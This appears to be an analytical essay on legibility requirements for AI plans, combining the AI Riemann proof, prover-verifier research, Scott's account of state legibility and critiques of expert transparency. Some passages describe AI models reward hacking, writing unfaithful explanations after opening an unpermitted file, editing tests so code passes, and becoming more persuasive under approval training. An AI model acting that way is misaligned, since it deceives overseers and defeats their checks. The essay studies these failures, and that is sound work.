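# Does requiring legible AI plans cost capability or produce false legibility?

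## What a legibility requirement is and the two ways it can fail

A legibility requirement is a rule that an AI system's plan can be accepted only if its overseer can follow the reasons for it. A plan here is any output that someone puts forward for acceptance before anyone has seen its results, such as a course of action, a decision or the solution to a problem. The overseer is the person, institution or weaker AI model that accepts or refuses the plan. The rule is meant to help because AI systems now produce work that their users could not have produced, and an overseer who cannot follow a plan has little reason to accept it except trust in its source. But the rule can shut out some good plans because they are hard to explain, and let through some bad ones because they are easy to make look clear.

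On 20 November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Other Lean users checked it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No readable paper came with it. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), a written-out version would be 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge did not think he could produce anything readable.

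The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the solution, has neither accepted nor rejected the proof so far. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the announcement historic and the road to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" arduous. The prize rules, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* summarises them, also require refereed publication, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance among mathematicians, so even a clearly written proof would have to wait. But the institute ties that broad acceptance to understanding, so one reason the correct solution has not been accepted is that nobody can follow it.

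### How language models come to produce plans

Most of the plans in dispute come from language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it and can then write answers, computer code or proofs. A model often writes out some working, called a chain of thought, before answering. Prompting a model to do this tends to make its answers more accurate. The working also gives readers something to inspect, but *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that they may not be able to follow it.

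Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more common. The score can come from an answer key, a human rater or a second model. Training makes the model better at earning a high score, which may not be what the developer cared about.

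Goodhart's law describes that gap. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The corresponding failure in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

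When plans haven't been selected for clarity, a clear explanation is some evidence of a sound plan, because muddled thinking usually produces muddled writing. So an overseer starts to reward clarity. The model can earn that reward by thinking better or by explaining bad thinking more smoothly, and training will tend to strengthen whichever the model finds more easily. If that is smoother writing, clarity will no longer be much evidence of a sound plan.

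### Legible to whom, and in how long

A plan is legible when a given overseer can follow its explanation in the time available and would spot an error if there were one. Kirchner and colleagues use nearly the same definition and compare legibility to the written opinions we ask of courts. Spotting errors matters most, because a reader can feel that they are following something that makes no sense. One can test whether a plan is legible to someone by planting mistakes in similar plans and counting how many that person catches. A plan has false legibility when it seems sound and easy to follow but the overseer would miss its errors.

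Whether a plan is legible therefore depends on who is reading it. For example, Joel Reymont wanted a working debugger on his Mac for the programming language OCaml, so he had AI models write one into the OCaml compiler, the program that turns OCaml code into something a machine can run. In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, he wrote that he had not typed any of the code himself. He is not a compiler developer and would not have known how to build the feature, but he could follow the implementation and reason about it, and all the tests passed. The maintainers rejected the patch. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* lists their reasons as copyright worries, a lack of people to review it and a poor fit with the project's practices.

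So the same 13,000 lines were readable to a man with several days and a strong wish to have the feature, and too much for a handful of volunteers with other work to do. (Whether Reymont would have caught a subtle mistake in code he could not have written is a separate question, and "I can follow it" does not settle it.)

Even experts can struggle to read what a model writes. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a story from Melissa Lee of Monash University about a senior colleague who found that the model had solved one of his favourite problems. He tried to read the paper, found it unintelligible, and told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it in the bin. The story is second-hand and the rejection hypothetical, but he was about as well placed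 to understand the paper as a reader can be.

Legibility also depends on how much time the reader has. Kirchner and colleagues measured how legible a model's solutions to school mathematics problems were by giving human judges 45 seconds for each. With an hour per problem, the judges would presumably have had little difficulty, and the same texts would have counted as legible. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) base their whole complaint about the OpenAI release on the scarcity of readers' time. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes credible through a community of readers who criticise and reuse it. In their view, that process depends on human attention, which a flood of dense manuscripts uses up. The arithmetic partly supports them, since a competent reader who spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need almost fourteen years,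 even if every one were perfectly clear.

### What legibility is not

Legibility often occurs alongside several related properties, so people confuse them, and a rule meant to secure one may secure only another.

A plan's legibility depends on whether a reader can check it, not on how simple it is. A rota for 300 nurses covers many pages, yet a ward manager can go through it row by row and find any nurse who has two shifts at once. "Sell all the stock on Tuesday" is a simple plan, but nobody can tell from it whether selling on Tuesday is a mistake. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the same point with sorting code that is faster and shorter but harder to read.

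An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Suppose a model finds the answer to a division problem in a file it had no permission to open, then writes out a flawless long division ending in the same number. The division is legible because a reader would catch any slip in it, but it is a false report of how the model got the answer. A printout of every arithmetic operation inside the model would be faithful but unreadable. Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that an account of a model's reasoning can be accurate and arbitrarily complicated, while legibility concerns whether a reader can check the solution, regardless of how the model thought of it.

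Whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones matters more for some plans than for others. A reader can check a long division without knowing how the AI arrived at it. But advice to hire one candidate over another rests on judgements the reader cannot redo, so the real reasons matter a great deal.

The Riemann proof shows that an output can be checkable without being legible. An output is checkable when a verifier accepts correct outputs and cannot be led to accept incorrect ones. Several independent programs checked Alpöge's proof, and two of them have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. People still had to read the statement of the theorem, which experts had vetted in advance, but not the 17 million lines of the proof. A more ordinary case is an output that is legible but not checkable. A site engineer may be able to catch honest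 slips in a colleague's load calculation and still be fooled by a calculation written to deceive. The engineer is not a verifier in the strict sense, because a verifier must reject every incorrect output, including those an adversary designs to pass.

People who dislike the proof sometimes blur the difference between understanding it and confirming that it is correct. In the *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics held that no human being can reasonably claim to understand the document and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. About three hours later, the Lean users published their verification, which undercuts the second claim. The first still stands, and the Lean users seem to agree with it, since they look forward to people explaining the new ideas.

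De Toffoli and Duede propose in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and learn from. On that definition, a checked but unreadable proof is missing part of what makes it a proof, even if it is correct.

The loss from refusing an illegible plan depends on why the overseer wants to understand it. The Clay Mathematics Institute set up its prizes partly to deepen human understanding of mathematics, so understanding is part of what it pays for. Most overseers want understanding as evidence that a plan will work. Someone who must approve a bridge design, for example, wants to understand it to judge whether the bridge will stand. If they had better evidence from another source, they could do without the understanding. Unfortunately, most plans, such as a proposal for a town to build a reservoir, can't be certified by a program the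 way Lean certifies a proof.

A persuasive plan is one that the overseer accepts, for whatever reason. A confident memo with good charts and a sign error in an appendix that no one opens is persuasive but not legible to its readers. A legible bad plan should be unpersuasive, because its readers can see what is wrong with it. An overseer who counts approvals is measuring persuasiveness, and needs outside information about which plans were good to infer anything about legibility from those approvals.

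Monitorability is the degree to which someone reading a model's reasoning, rather than the plan it hands over, can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. A model's working notes might be so full of private abbreviations that a reader can make out only that it intends to edit the tests so that its program passes. That reader can't follow the plan but has learned the most important fact about it. A model's final report may be legible line by line, but if nobody kept the model's reasoning, there is nothing to monitor.

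### Where the demand can fall

"Show us something we can follow" has quite different effects depending on the point at which the overseer insists on it.

The mildest version is a check on finished plans, in which the overseer accepts or refuses whatever the system produces. Mathematicians have long had a check of this kind. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 replies from the mathematical community, describes the norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Authors are expected to meet this norm before any referee sees the work. Reymont would say he met a similar standard for his compiler patch, and the maintainers had their own check later.

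A gate alone doesn't change the system. It can reject good plans, and it can let bad ones through at the overseer's error rate, but it doesn't train the system to make bad plans look better. If people can retry freely, however, the gate selects for explanations that pass, even without training. Suppose an overseer catches a certain bad plan 95% of the time, and the plan's sponsor has a model rewrite the explanation and resubmit it until it passes. If each attempt is independent, the plan has a 64% chance of passing within twenty attempts.

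Reinforcement learning does the same thing deliberately and on a much larger scale when the developer uses the overseer's approval as the reward. Each approval then changes the system. The result depends heavily on what else goes into the reward. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key, so they could reward solutions for being both correct and convincing to a smaller model. They also tried rewarding convincingness alone and called this version "Iterative Goodharting", which suggests they expected convincingness to become a worse guide to correctness as the model was trained on it. Many real plans have no answer key at the time of training, so the developer can rely only on the overseer's impression.

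An overseer can also require a readable chain of thought along with a readable plan, either as a condition for acting on the plan or as something to reward in training. The reasoning might reveal things that can't be seen in the finished plan. But there is reason to think that making reasoning readable involves a tradeoff with performance. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its written solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible, while the answers stayed correct. In their experiment the reasoning and the solution were the same text, so any requirement on one applied to the other. They suggest separating them, so that the model reasons in whatever form works best and then writes a proof of correctness for the reader. The requirement would then apply only to the finished product. This may well preserve performance,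 but the overseer would lose whatever they hoped to learn from the reasoning.

### Good plans refused, bad plans accepted

A legibility requirement can fail through false rejection, where the overseer turns down a good plan because they could not follow it, or false acceptance, where the overseer approves a bad plan because it looked clear and sound. Any imperfect test makes both kinds of mistake, but legibility requirements are unusual in that false acceptances are easier to detect. The flaws in a bad plan usually show up eventually if someone carries it out, whereas nobody finds out how a rejected plan would have gone. An institution that learns only from its visible mistakes will therefore tend to tighten the rule.

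Part of the loss can also happen before the overseer reviews a plan. If a system, or the person running it, learns which plans get approved, either may stop submitting plans that are hard to explain. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen attributes this response to oversight, among others, to human experts. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the performance lost because outputs must be legible, measured against the same system without that requirement. It includes losses from plans the overseer refused and from better plans the system no longer makes.

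Suppose a system submits 1,000 plans, of which 200 are good and 800 are bad. It can explain 120 of the good plans to the overseer but not the other 80. The overseer accepts the 120, refuses the 80, and mistakenly accepts 40 bad plans. Of the 160 accepted plans, 75% are good, compared with 20% of all those submitted. The developer then trains the system on the overseer's approval. The overseer still accepts the same 120 good plans, but the system gets better at presenting the bad ones, and 240 of those now pass. The share of accepted plans that are good falls to 33%.

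To compare outcomes, we assign a value of 10 to an explainable good plan, 25 to an unexplainable good plan and −20 to a bad plan. A refused plan is worth 0, whether it is good or bad.

| | No gate | Gate | Gate after approval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Bad plans accepted | 800 | 40 | 240 |
| Good share of accepted plans | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Total value | −12,800 | 400 | −3,600 |
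| Average value per accepted plan | −12.8 | 2.5 | −10 |

The gate does much better here than accepting every plan, but the 80 good plans it rejects were worth 2,000 in total, five times the net value of the plans it accepts. After approval training, the overseer would do better to refuse every plan, which would yield zero. The 120 good plans it accepts bring in 1,200, which 60 bad plans would cancel. The overseer was already accepting 40 bad plans, so a rise in its error rate on bad plans from 5% to 7.5% is enough to reduce the gate's net value to zero.

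These results depend on the assumptions, probably most of all on the proportion of good plans. If that proportion is *g*, and the overseer still passes the 60% of good plans that are explainable and 5% of bad ones, then accepting every plan is worth *g*(0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 25) − 20(1 − *g*), or 36*g* − 20 per plan submitted. The gate is worth 6*g* − (1 − *g*), or 7*g* − 1. The two are equal when *g* is 19/29, about 66%, so the gate is better than accepting everything only when fewer than about two plans in three are good. An overseer who needs a legibility requirement often does not know whether their system falls below that threshold.

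The value of 25 for unexplainable good plans is a guess, based on the argument that a plan beyond what the overseer could have thought of may be both more valuable and harder to explain. But it is just as easy to imagine fields where the hard-to-explain plans are merely convoluted. In the example, this value affects how much is lost to false rejection, but not whether the gate is worth having. If unexplainable good plans were also worth only 10, accepting everything would come to −14,000, and the gate would still give 400. The value of a bad plan matters more. If it were −5 instead of −20, accepting everything would still lose 800, but the gate would give 1,000, and even the gate after approval training would break even.

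Finally, the example rests on the assumption that training on approval improves only the presentation of bad plans. Suppose the system also learned to explain all 80 of the lost good plans without reducing their value. The total would rise by 2,000, to −1,600, and the harm from the extra bad plans would still exceed the gain from the recovered good ones. Approval training has to limit the number of bad plans that pass, or turn some of them into good ones, to do better than no approval training. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model whose solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge over successive rounds, but they had correct answers to train against, and the developer in the example has only the overseer's approval.

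## What states gained and lost by making society legible

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, is the best-known account of the harm that legibility can do. Scott asked why so many ambitious state schemes to improve people's lives had ended badly. Part of his answer was that officials can manage only what they can record, so they kept rebuilding forests, farms and cities to make them easier to record.

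Scott uses "legible" in a slightly different sense from the one above. For him, a society is legible when an official who has never visited a place can identify, count and compare the people, land and goods in it. He gave an example in a 2010 symposium on the book, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. Each name tells the locals where the road goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher would struggle to tell which one an injured driver meant. The local names were already legible to the people who used them, but the state's name, Route 77, lets a stranger identify the road too.

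### The German forests

In the 18th century, the rulers of Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much money their forests would bring in each year, so their officials treated a forest as a quantity of saleable timber and firewood. This left out most of what was in it, including the mushrooms, the insects and most of the birds. Villagers fed leaves to their animals, ate the nuts, made medicines from bark and roots, and cut branches for fence posts, but the accounts omitted these uses because they produced no revenue for the crown.

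To measure the timber, the foresters then sorted trees into five size classes and used the geometry of cones to estimate how much wood a standard tree of each class would yield. According to the book, assistants walked through a sample plot in a line with nails in five colours and hammered one into each tree to mark its class. They counted the trees in each class by subtracting the nails they had left from the nails they started with. The foresters used those counts and some assumptions about growth to draw up tables of how much they could cut each year without depleting the stock.

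Up to this point the forest was almost unharmed. Foresters then set out to grow forests that matched the tables, planting Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all one species and one age, in straight rows. Crews could tend these plantations by a few simple rules, and merchants could buy the logs in uniform lots. The young trees also benefited from soil that the old mixed forest had built up, which the accounts left out. Yields stayed steady and costs low for nearly a century, long enough for German forestry to become the world standard.

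But in clearing away undergrowth and dead wood, the foresters had driven out many of the insects, birds and mammals that helped to make new soil. Once the old stock of nutrients ran out, growth fell steeply. Trees of the same age and species also went down together in storms, and pests that fed on that species had an almost unlimited supply of food. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who estimated that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

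That figure compares later spruce with earlier spruce, so it doesn't show whether the plantations eventually produced less timber than the old forest had. If the first generation yielded 40% more than the old forest, a 25% fall would still have left yields 5% above the old forest's. The case against the plantations probably rests less on timber than on what owners later spent on fertiliser and pesticide, and on what the villagers lost.

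A plan for a spruce plantation would have met almost any legibility requirement a finance minister could impose. It had tables, a clear argument and, later, decades of good results. The minister could follow every step but had little chance of spotting the error, because the foresters themselves did not understand how the old forest renewed its soil. This was false legibility, and it required no deception. The old forest would have failed the same requirement, because no one could have written down why it worked. The plantation's flaws took about a century to appear. By then, as *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) recounts from the book, Germany's methods had spread to Southeast Asia and done ecological damage there too.

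### Knowledge that the records left out

Scott borrows the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that people gain by doing something for a long time in one place. In one of his examples, Squanto, a Native American, is said to have told English settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. In a late spring the oak leaves come out late too, so the advice still works, whereas a fixed date would be easier for a government to print but wrong. Some mētis can't be put into words. A captain who has crossed an ocean hands the ship over to a local pilot to enter the harbour, and the pilot probably couldn't write a manual that would let the captain manage alone.

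The economist Friedrich Hayek had made much the same argument against central planning decades earlier, and DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, complains that Scott barely acknowledges it. Hayek's version adds that the knowledge an economy needs exists only in scattered pieces, and that producers in a market can act on their own piece without passing it up to a planner. A farmer doesn't have to explain to the grain merchant why she planted late, because the merchant can look at the grain. So people can benefit from knowledge they couldn't understand, as long as they can judge the product before they pay for it.

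Tanzania's government destroyed a good deal of mētis between 1973 and 1976, when it moved five million farmers and their families into new villages. President Julius Nyerere argued, reasonably, that the state could not bring schools, clean water or tractors to people scattered across the countryside. Villagers were also easier to tax. But officials put many of the new villages beside all-weather roads, on poor or unfamiliar soil, and too far from the fields for farmers to guard their crops. Herders who had to bring their cattle to a single place ruined the pasture around it. Much of what the farmers and herders knew was about land they no longer lived on.

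In other cases the practice survived and the record was wrong. Scott distinguishes facts on paper from facts on the ground, as when squatters work land registered to somebody else. Tanzanian farmers smuggled, traded unofficially and ran away, and DeLong reports Scott's view that this made the policy less destructive. An official who saw only the paperwork could have credited the plan with whatever the farmers achieved by evading it. Scott makes the same point with Parisian taxi drivers, who protest by obeying every traffic regulation, which brings traffic to a halt. Traffic normally moves partly because drivers break the rules sensibly, which nobody could learn from the rulebook.

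People also change their behavior to suit what the state records. At the end of the 18th century, France began to tax houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. The count was a good guide to the size of a house until peasants started building with as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover its losses by raising the rate per window, but Scott says in the Cato Unbound symposium that the effects on the health of the rural population lasted for over a century.

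### When legibility leads to disaster

Scott doesn't claim that legibility causes disasters by itself. In the book's introduction he names four conditions and says that a full-scale disaster needs all of them:

1. The state has ordered nature and society for administration, which is to say it has made them legible.
2. Its planners believe in what Scott calls high modernism, an excessive confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific principles.
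3. The state is authoritarian, and willing to force the design on people.
4. Society is too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or colonial rule.

Soviet collectivisation met all four of Scott's conditions, and it killed around ten million people according to the high estimates, which he finds increasingly credible. Route 77 meets only the first condition.

Some readers think the list shows that authoritarianism is the main problem. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares it to blaming the worst wildfires on brush, drought, wind and a committed arsonist, and concludes that the book should have been a critique of authoritarianism first. *High modernism and expert knowledge* reads Scott similarly, calling his perspective anti-authoritarian and not anti-scientific.

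This seems right about the death tolls but less so about the forest, where the soil would have run down under an elected forestry board too. Coercion affects how many people a bad plan hurts and how hard it is to stop. But the planners' blind spots come from what they chose to count, so an overseer with no power to coerce anyone can still have blind spots.

### What legible states achieved

Scott's critics mostly accept his disasters and object to his choice of cases. DeLong asks why he opens with German forestry when England, a century or so earlier, had used systematic experiments to find which crop rotations and nutrients would keep yields high. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his 2017 *Book Review*, says that Scott "basically admits to stacking the dice". Scott himself admits that people in unplanned old cities had life expectancies in the forties, with no sewers and widespread cholera,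 and that the Green Revolution saved millions of lives. His book also credits the US Centers for Disease Control with detecting AIDS and Legionnaires' disease through reports from a network of hospitals, which a single doctor with two odd cases could hardly have done, however much mētis she had.

Records also help people claim what they are owed. *Going the Last Mile* (Harbers and Hunter, 2026) describes elderly people in the Global South who had no official proof of their age or identity and so remained invisible to the state until social pensions made them legible. *Identifying the Rich* (Bowles, 2023) studies a very different case from Nyerere's villages, also in Tanzania. It treats civil registration as an exchange in which citizens give the state information and get documents back. In his reply to the symposium, Scott grants that replacing the medieval estates with a standard French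 citizen, who had equal rights, was a great emancipation. He adds that it also made it possible to conscript those citizens for Napoleon's wars.

Political scientists have tried to measure the gains. In *The Lay of the Land* (2020), Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues compiled data on whether states had institutions such as regular censuses, statistical yearbooks and population registers. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer combined cross-country statistics with the histories of Argentina and Chile, and found that a state's capacity to gather information contributes to its capacity to tax. But *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the land survey France began under Napoleon, argues that when politics is unstable, better records may raise revenue only locally.

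These findings are good evidence that legible states collect more tax, and tax pays for sewers and schools. They are weaker evidence against Scott, who never doubted that legibility helps a state get what it measures. He says Stalin's collective farms, for example, produced food badly but let the state take the grain and control the countryside. Revenue alone would likewise have made the spruce plantations look like a success for most of a century. Settling the dispute would require measuring the unrecorded losses too, which is hard without records.

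### From states to the overseers of AI

Several works apply Scott's idea to AI, but they tend to treat AI as a tool for making other things legible. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) treats facial recognition as a way for governments and other institutions to make people legible. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) discusses using AI to help institutions take account of what things mean to people, and explicitly sets aside what is legible inside the models. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) comes closer to this report's question because it considers making the government itself legible. It argues that earlier technologies made government more capable but more opaque, and that AI could explain technical decisions to courts, Congress and the public.

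Scott's states simplified what they governed, whereas an AI's overseer requires the planner to explain its plan. A minister could have asked the foresters for better reasons without changing the forest. A legibility requirement on the planners could have helped the farmers of Tanzania, since nobody could make the planners justify the move to them or stop it if the reasons were bad. Scott's fourth condition is roughly the absence of anyone with that power. On this reading, his book supports making planners explain themselves, at least when the planner is powerful and the people affected are not.

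Farrell (2008), in *Seeing Like "Seeing Like a State"*, draws on John Brewer's history of the British state to argue that official records constrain governments as well as help them. Eighteenth-century lobbyists learned to use the government's own statistics against it. Wire drawers, for example, used figures from the poor law to argue for repealing the duty on gold and silver. Farrell adds that this works only where there is a public able to use the figures. Similarly, an AI's overseer needs enough time and skill to find fault with the AI's account of its plan.

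Illegibility can also protect the wrong people. In Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), DeLong describes how the emperor Justinian complained in 542 that landlords were diverting his soldiers to serve as hired thugs on their private estates. The countryside was illegible to Justinian, which suited the landlords. An overseer who can't follow an AI agent's work can't tell from that alone whether the agent is using good methods it can't explain or spending the overseer's resources on something else.

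An AI's unexplained plan deserves less respect than Scott asks for mētis. Villagers relied on methods backed by long experience, and they went hungry if those methods failed. A novel plan from an AI has no such history. An overseer has better reason to accept an unexplained plan if the system has made many similar plans before and their results came in quickly. Those conditions might hold for scheduling deliveries, but they are unlikely to hold for managing a forest.

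Scott's cases apply best when a model is trained on its overseer's approval. German foresters measured their forests and then grew new ones to suit the measurements, and such a model may likewise drop plans that are hard to explain. Unlike a forest, a model writes its own reports, so it can also make the report look better without changing the plan, much as French householders cut down on windows without making their houses smaller. Scott also notes that an outsider in an illegible community needs a local guide, who can manipulate them if they have no independent way of checking. An overseer who relies on a model to explain its own plan is in that position.

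States also try to make their own schools and clinics legible. This may be the closest parallel to requiring legible AI plans, because the overseer is looking at agents who work for it. Phillips's *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age* compares different official records of the same school to measure how legible such places are. A preliminary assessment of what happens once a school or clinic becomes legible found "not much". Justinian may have faced a similar problem. He knew that landlords were taking his soldiers, and one of those landlords had run his administration in the East.

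## Experts who must justify themselves to outsiders

In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments set targets for teachers, doctors and police officers, inspected their records and ranked schools and hospitals in league tables. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that this made the professions more trustworthy, partly because people behave differently when they know outsiders will read their reasons.

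O'Neill worries that people who expect everything they write to become public "may massage the truth". An employer who would once have warned a colleague about a bad worker writes a bland reference instead. The public then has more documents but learns less from them. She thinks deception harms trust far more than secrecy does, so she sees little gain in a policy that reduces secrecy but encourages deception.

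She also points out that people reported less trust in the professions over the same years. This is weak evidence because, as she notes, people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations and get cross about delays. But her account of the bland reference is plausible without the polls.

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, agrees with O'Neill and thinks she underestimated the harm. As he reads her, the experts carry on as before and only their paperwork changes. That is a little unfair, since her lectures also describe schools choosing the exam board with the easiest papers and hospitals concentrating on whatever shortens the waiting list. But she blames those changes on targets, and Nguyen's argument covers any demand that experts explain themselves to outsiders. It has four steps:

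1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of the experts' actual reasons are unavailable to non-experts.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts do and what they say about it.

### Can outsiders follow an expert's reasons?

The first step is true by definition, because Nguyen uses "public transparency" to mean opening expert work to assessment by the public or its non-expert representatives. The term doesn't cover experts who answer to other experts, as a philosophy department could by sending its students' essays to philosophers elsewhere for rating. That might satisfy someone who trusts philosophers in general, but not a state legislator who suspects the subject is worthless.

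Nguyen calls the second step the linchpin. Some expert reasons are fully written down, but judging them takes training. A statistician may notice that a researcher ran many analyses and reported only the one that worked, where a layperson sees an ordinary table of results. Other reasons are never written down. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it needs urgent attention, but may be unable to say how much each sign counted. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's idea that beginners follow explicit rules and experts gradually leave them behind. If that's right, experts who are allowed to use only the reasons they can spell out will have to reason like beginners.

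The statistical example is the weaker of the two, because an outsider could hire a statistician. Nguyen would answer that this only moves the problem, since the outsider now has to trust the statistician. That's true, but a second statistician with no stake in the result seems a good deal safer to trust than the first.

The paediatrician is a harder case, but an overseer who doesn't understand her quick judgments can still check them by recording which babies she picks out and comparing the list with later test results. Nguyen uses "litmus test" to mean a result that non-experts can recognise as success. Bridge-building has one, since anyone can see whether a bridge is still standing. Nguyen thinks art and ethics have none, and outsiders who try to supply one often choose badly. For example, people who dismiss wine experts for failing to tell red from white by taste don't know that some reds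 are light and some whites are heavy.

So an overseer who insists on explicit reasons probably loses most in fields without a litmus test. Those are also the fields where the overseer has the least evidence that the experts' intuition is any good, and the experts may not have much either. The paediatrician learned from babies who turned out to be ill or well, but it is less clear what somebody who awards arts grants learns from.

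Psychologists also disagree about how much of their own judgement people can introspect on. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a book in which Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious decision-making fails to replicate. If they are right, experts may be able to report more of their reasons than Dreyfus supposed. This wouldn't refute Nguyen's argument, which requires only that some important part of expertise be tacit. Laypeople may also fail to understand reasons that experts are conscious of. But it would mean that transparency does less harm.

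Even a trained overseer may lack the time to follow an expert's reasons. Nguyen gives the example of a scientist who becomes a chief executive and can no longer study the company's research closely.

Nguyen makes a similar argument about reasons that depend on shared experience. At one university he knew, the staff of a support programme for LGBTQ+ students wanted a space that only those students could use. The administrators understood the staff's reasons in a minimal sense, but gave them much less weight than the objection that the space would be discriminatory. I think this problem differs from the paediatrician's, because a better explanation might not have helped.

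The third step depends on what the overseer can do to the expert. Nguyen's examples mostly involve overseers who control money, and an expert can more easily ignore an overseer who doesn't. He thinks some pressure would remain even without that control. For example, academics chase a high h-index, a public score based on citations, even at universities that don't use it to decide promotions.

### Deception, limitation and guidance

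Nguyen describes three ways experts respond to the pressure to justify themselves to outsiders. In deception, they decide as before and invent a reason for the record. For example, a doctor acts on trained instinct, then writes a reason on the form that fits the official diagnostic criteria. In limitation, experts take only actions for which they can find a genuine public justification, but use their own judgement to choose among them. In guidance, they adopt the public reasons as their own goals.

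Nguyen takes an example from the sociologist Jennifer Lena about the early history of the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA), the US agency that funds the arts. Members of Congress suspected the agency of nepotism and of handing out money for political advantage, and complained that the plays it funded had done badly at the box office. The agency could have replied that the plays were daring or brilliant. But although anyone could check box-office receipts, a member of Congress had no way to tell whether such a judgement was honest or a favour to a friend.

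Under limitation, the NEA would rule out plays that looked sure to lose money, then fund the best of the rest. Under guidance, it would simply look for hits. The agency could hardly deceive its overseers, because the receipts were public and it couldn't alter them. Nguyen generalises that experts can get away with deception when overseers rely on the experts' own records, but have to limit what they do when overseers can check their claims independently.

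If he is right, lax oversight harms decisions less than strict oversight, at least when the experts are honest and skilled. The patient still gets the treatment the doctor thought best, but the record is full of false reasons, so nobody can learn from it how good doctors decide. Under stricter checks, the records are more accurate and experts make fewer decisions that are hard to justify. The overseer never sees the decisions that the checks prevented, some of which would have been corrupt and others excellent.

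Even strict checks may miss the expert's motive. Box-office receipts show that a play sold tickets, but if several plays would sell, an official could still pick the one written by an old friend. So limitation restricts what a corrupt expert can do, but it doesn't reveal who is corrupt.

The US Army Corps of Engineers went further in letting its justifications guide its decisions. According to the historian Theodore Porter, whose *Trust in Numbers* (1995) is Nguyen's source, the Corps worked for over a century without cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's expected benefits and costs in money. Its engineers weighed different kinds of value and described them in words. Then Congress began to oversee the Corps directly, and members kept accusing the engineers of favouring one state over another. The engineers produced cost-benefit analyses to defend themselves, and in time came to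 use them as their main guide. They tended to stop considering anything without a price, such as the look of a valley.

Nguyen cites research on American law schools as an example of the same drift. When a magazine began to rank the schools, administrators at first weighed the rankings against other things they cared about, but within a decade most had made the rankings their primary goal. Experts who are merely paid to chase a number can still decide that something else matters more, but they lose that check once the number becomes their goal.

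These cases make the three responses believable, but they don't test the prediction about lax and independent checking. Doctors and arts administrators differ in many ways besides how closely anyone checks their work. Nguyen also says he chose the starkest examples he could find. He doesn't show that the Corps built better dams before it had to count the benefits. Some of the accusations of favouritism may have been true, in which case the old method protected bad projects as well as subtle ones. A better test would follow one profession before and after its overseers gained access to independent records.

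### The grandmaster and the novice

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar argument using the board game Go. Suppose a novice asks a grandmaster to justify every move, and to play whichever move has the best justification. The grandmaster will play worse, because much of their skill is a feel for the board that they can't put into words.

Kulveit compares this with AlphaGo, the program whose Move 37 surprised expert commentators in 2016. AlphaGo searches through possible continuations, and a person can read any one of them as a series of board positions. It also uses a neural network to score how promising a position is, and that score reflects a huge number of past games in a way nobody can briefly explain. A version that used more of its computing for search and less for the network would be easier to follow but play worse. Alternatively, a programmer could have AlphaGo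 pick a few continuations that happen to match the network's score. These might convince the novice, who would still have only a superficial idea of why the move was good.

He adds a danger that Nguyen's three responses don't cover. An expert may reach a sound conclusion by intuition, invent an argument for it, and then abandon the conclusion when a critic refutes the argument. The refutation shouldn't change the expert's mind much, because the argument was never the real reason for the conclusion.

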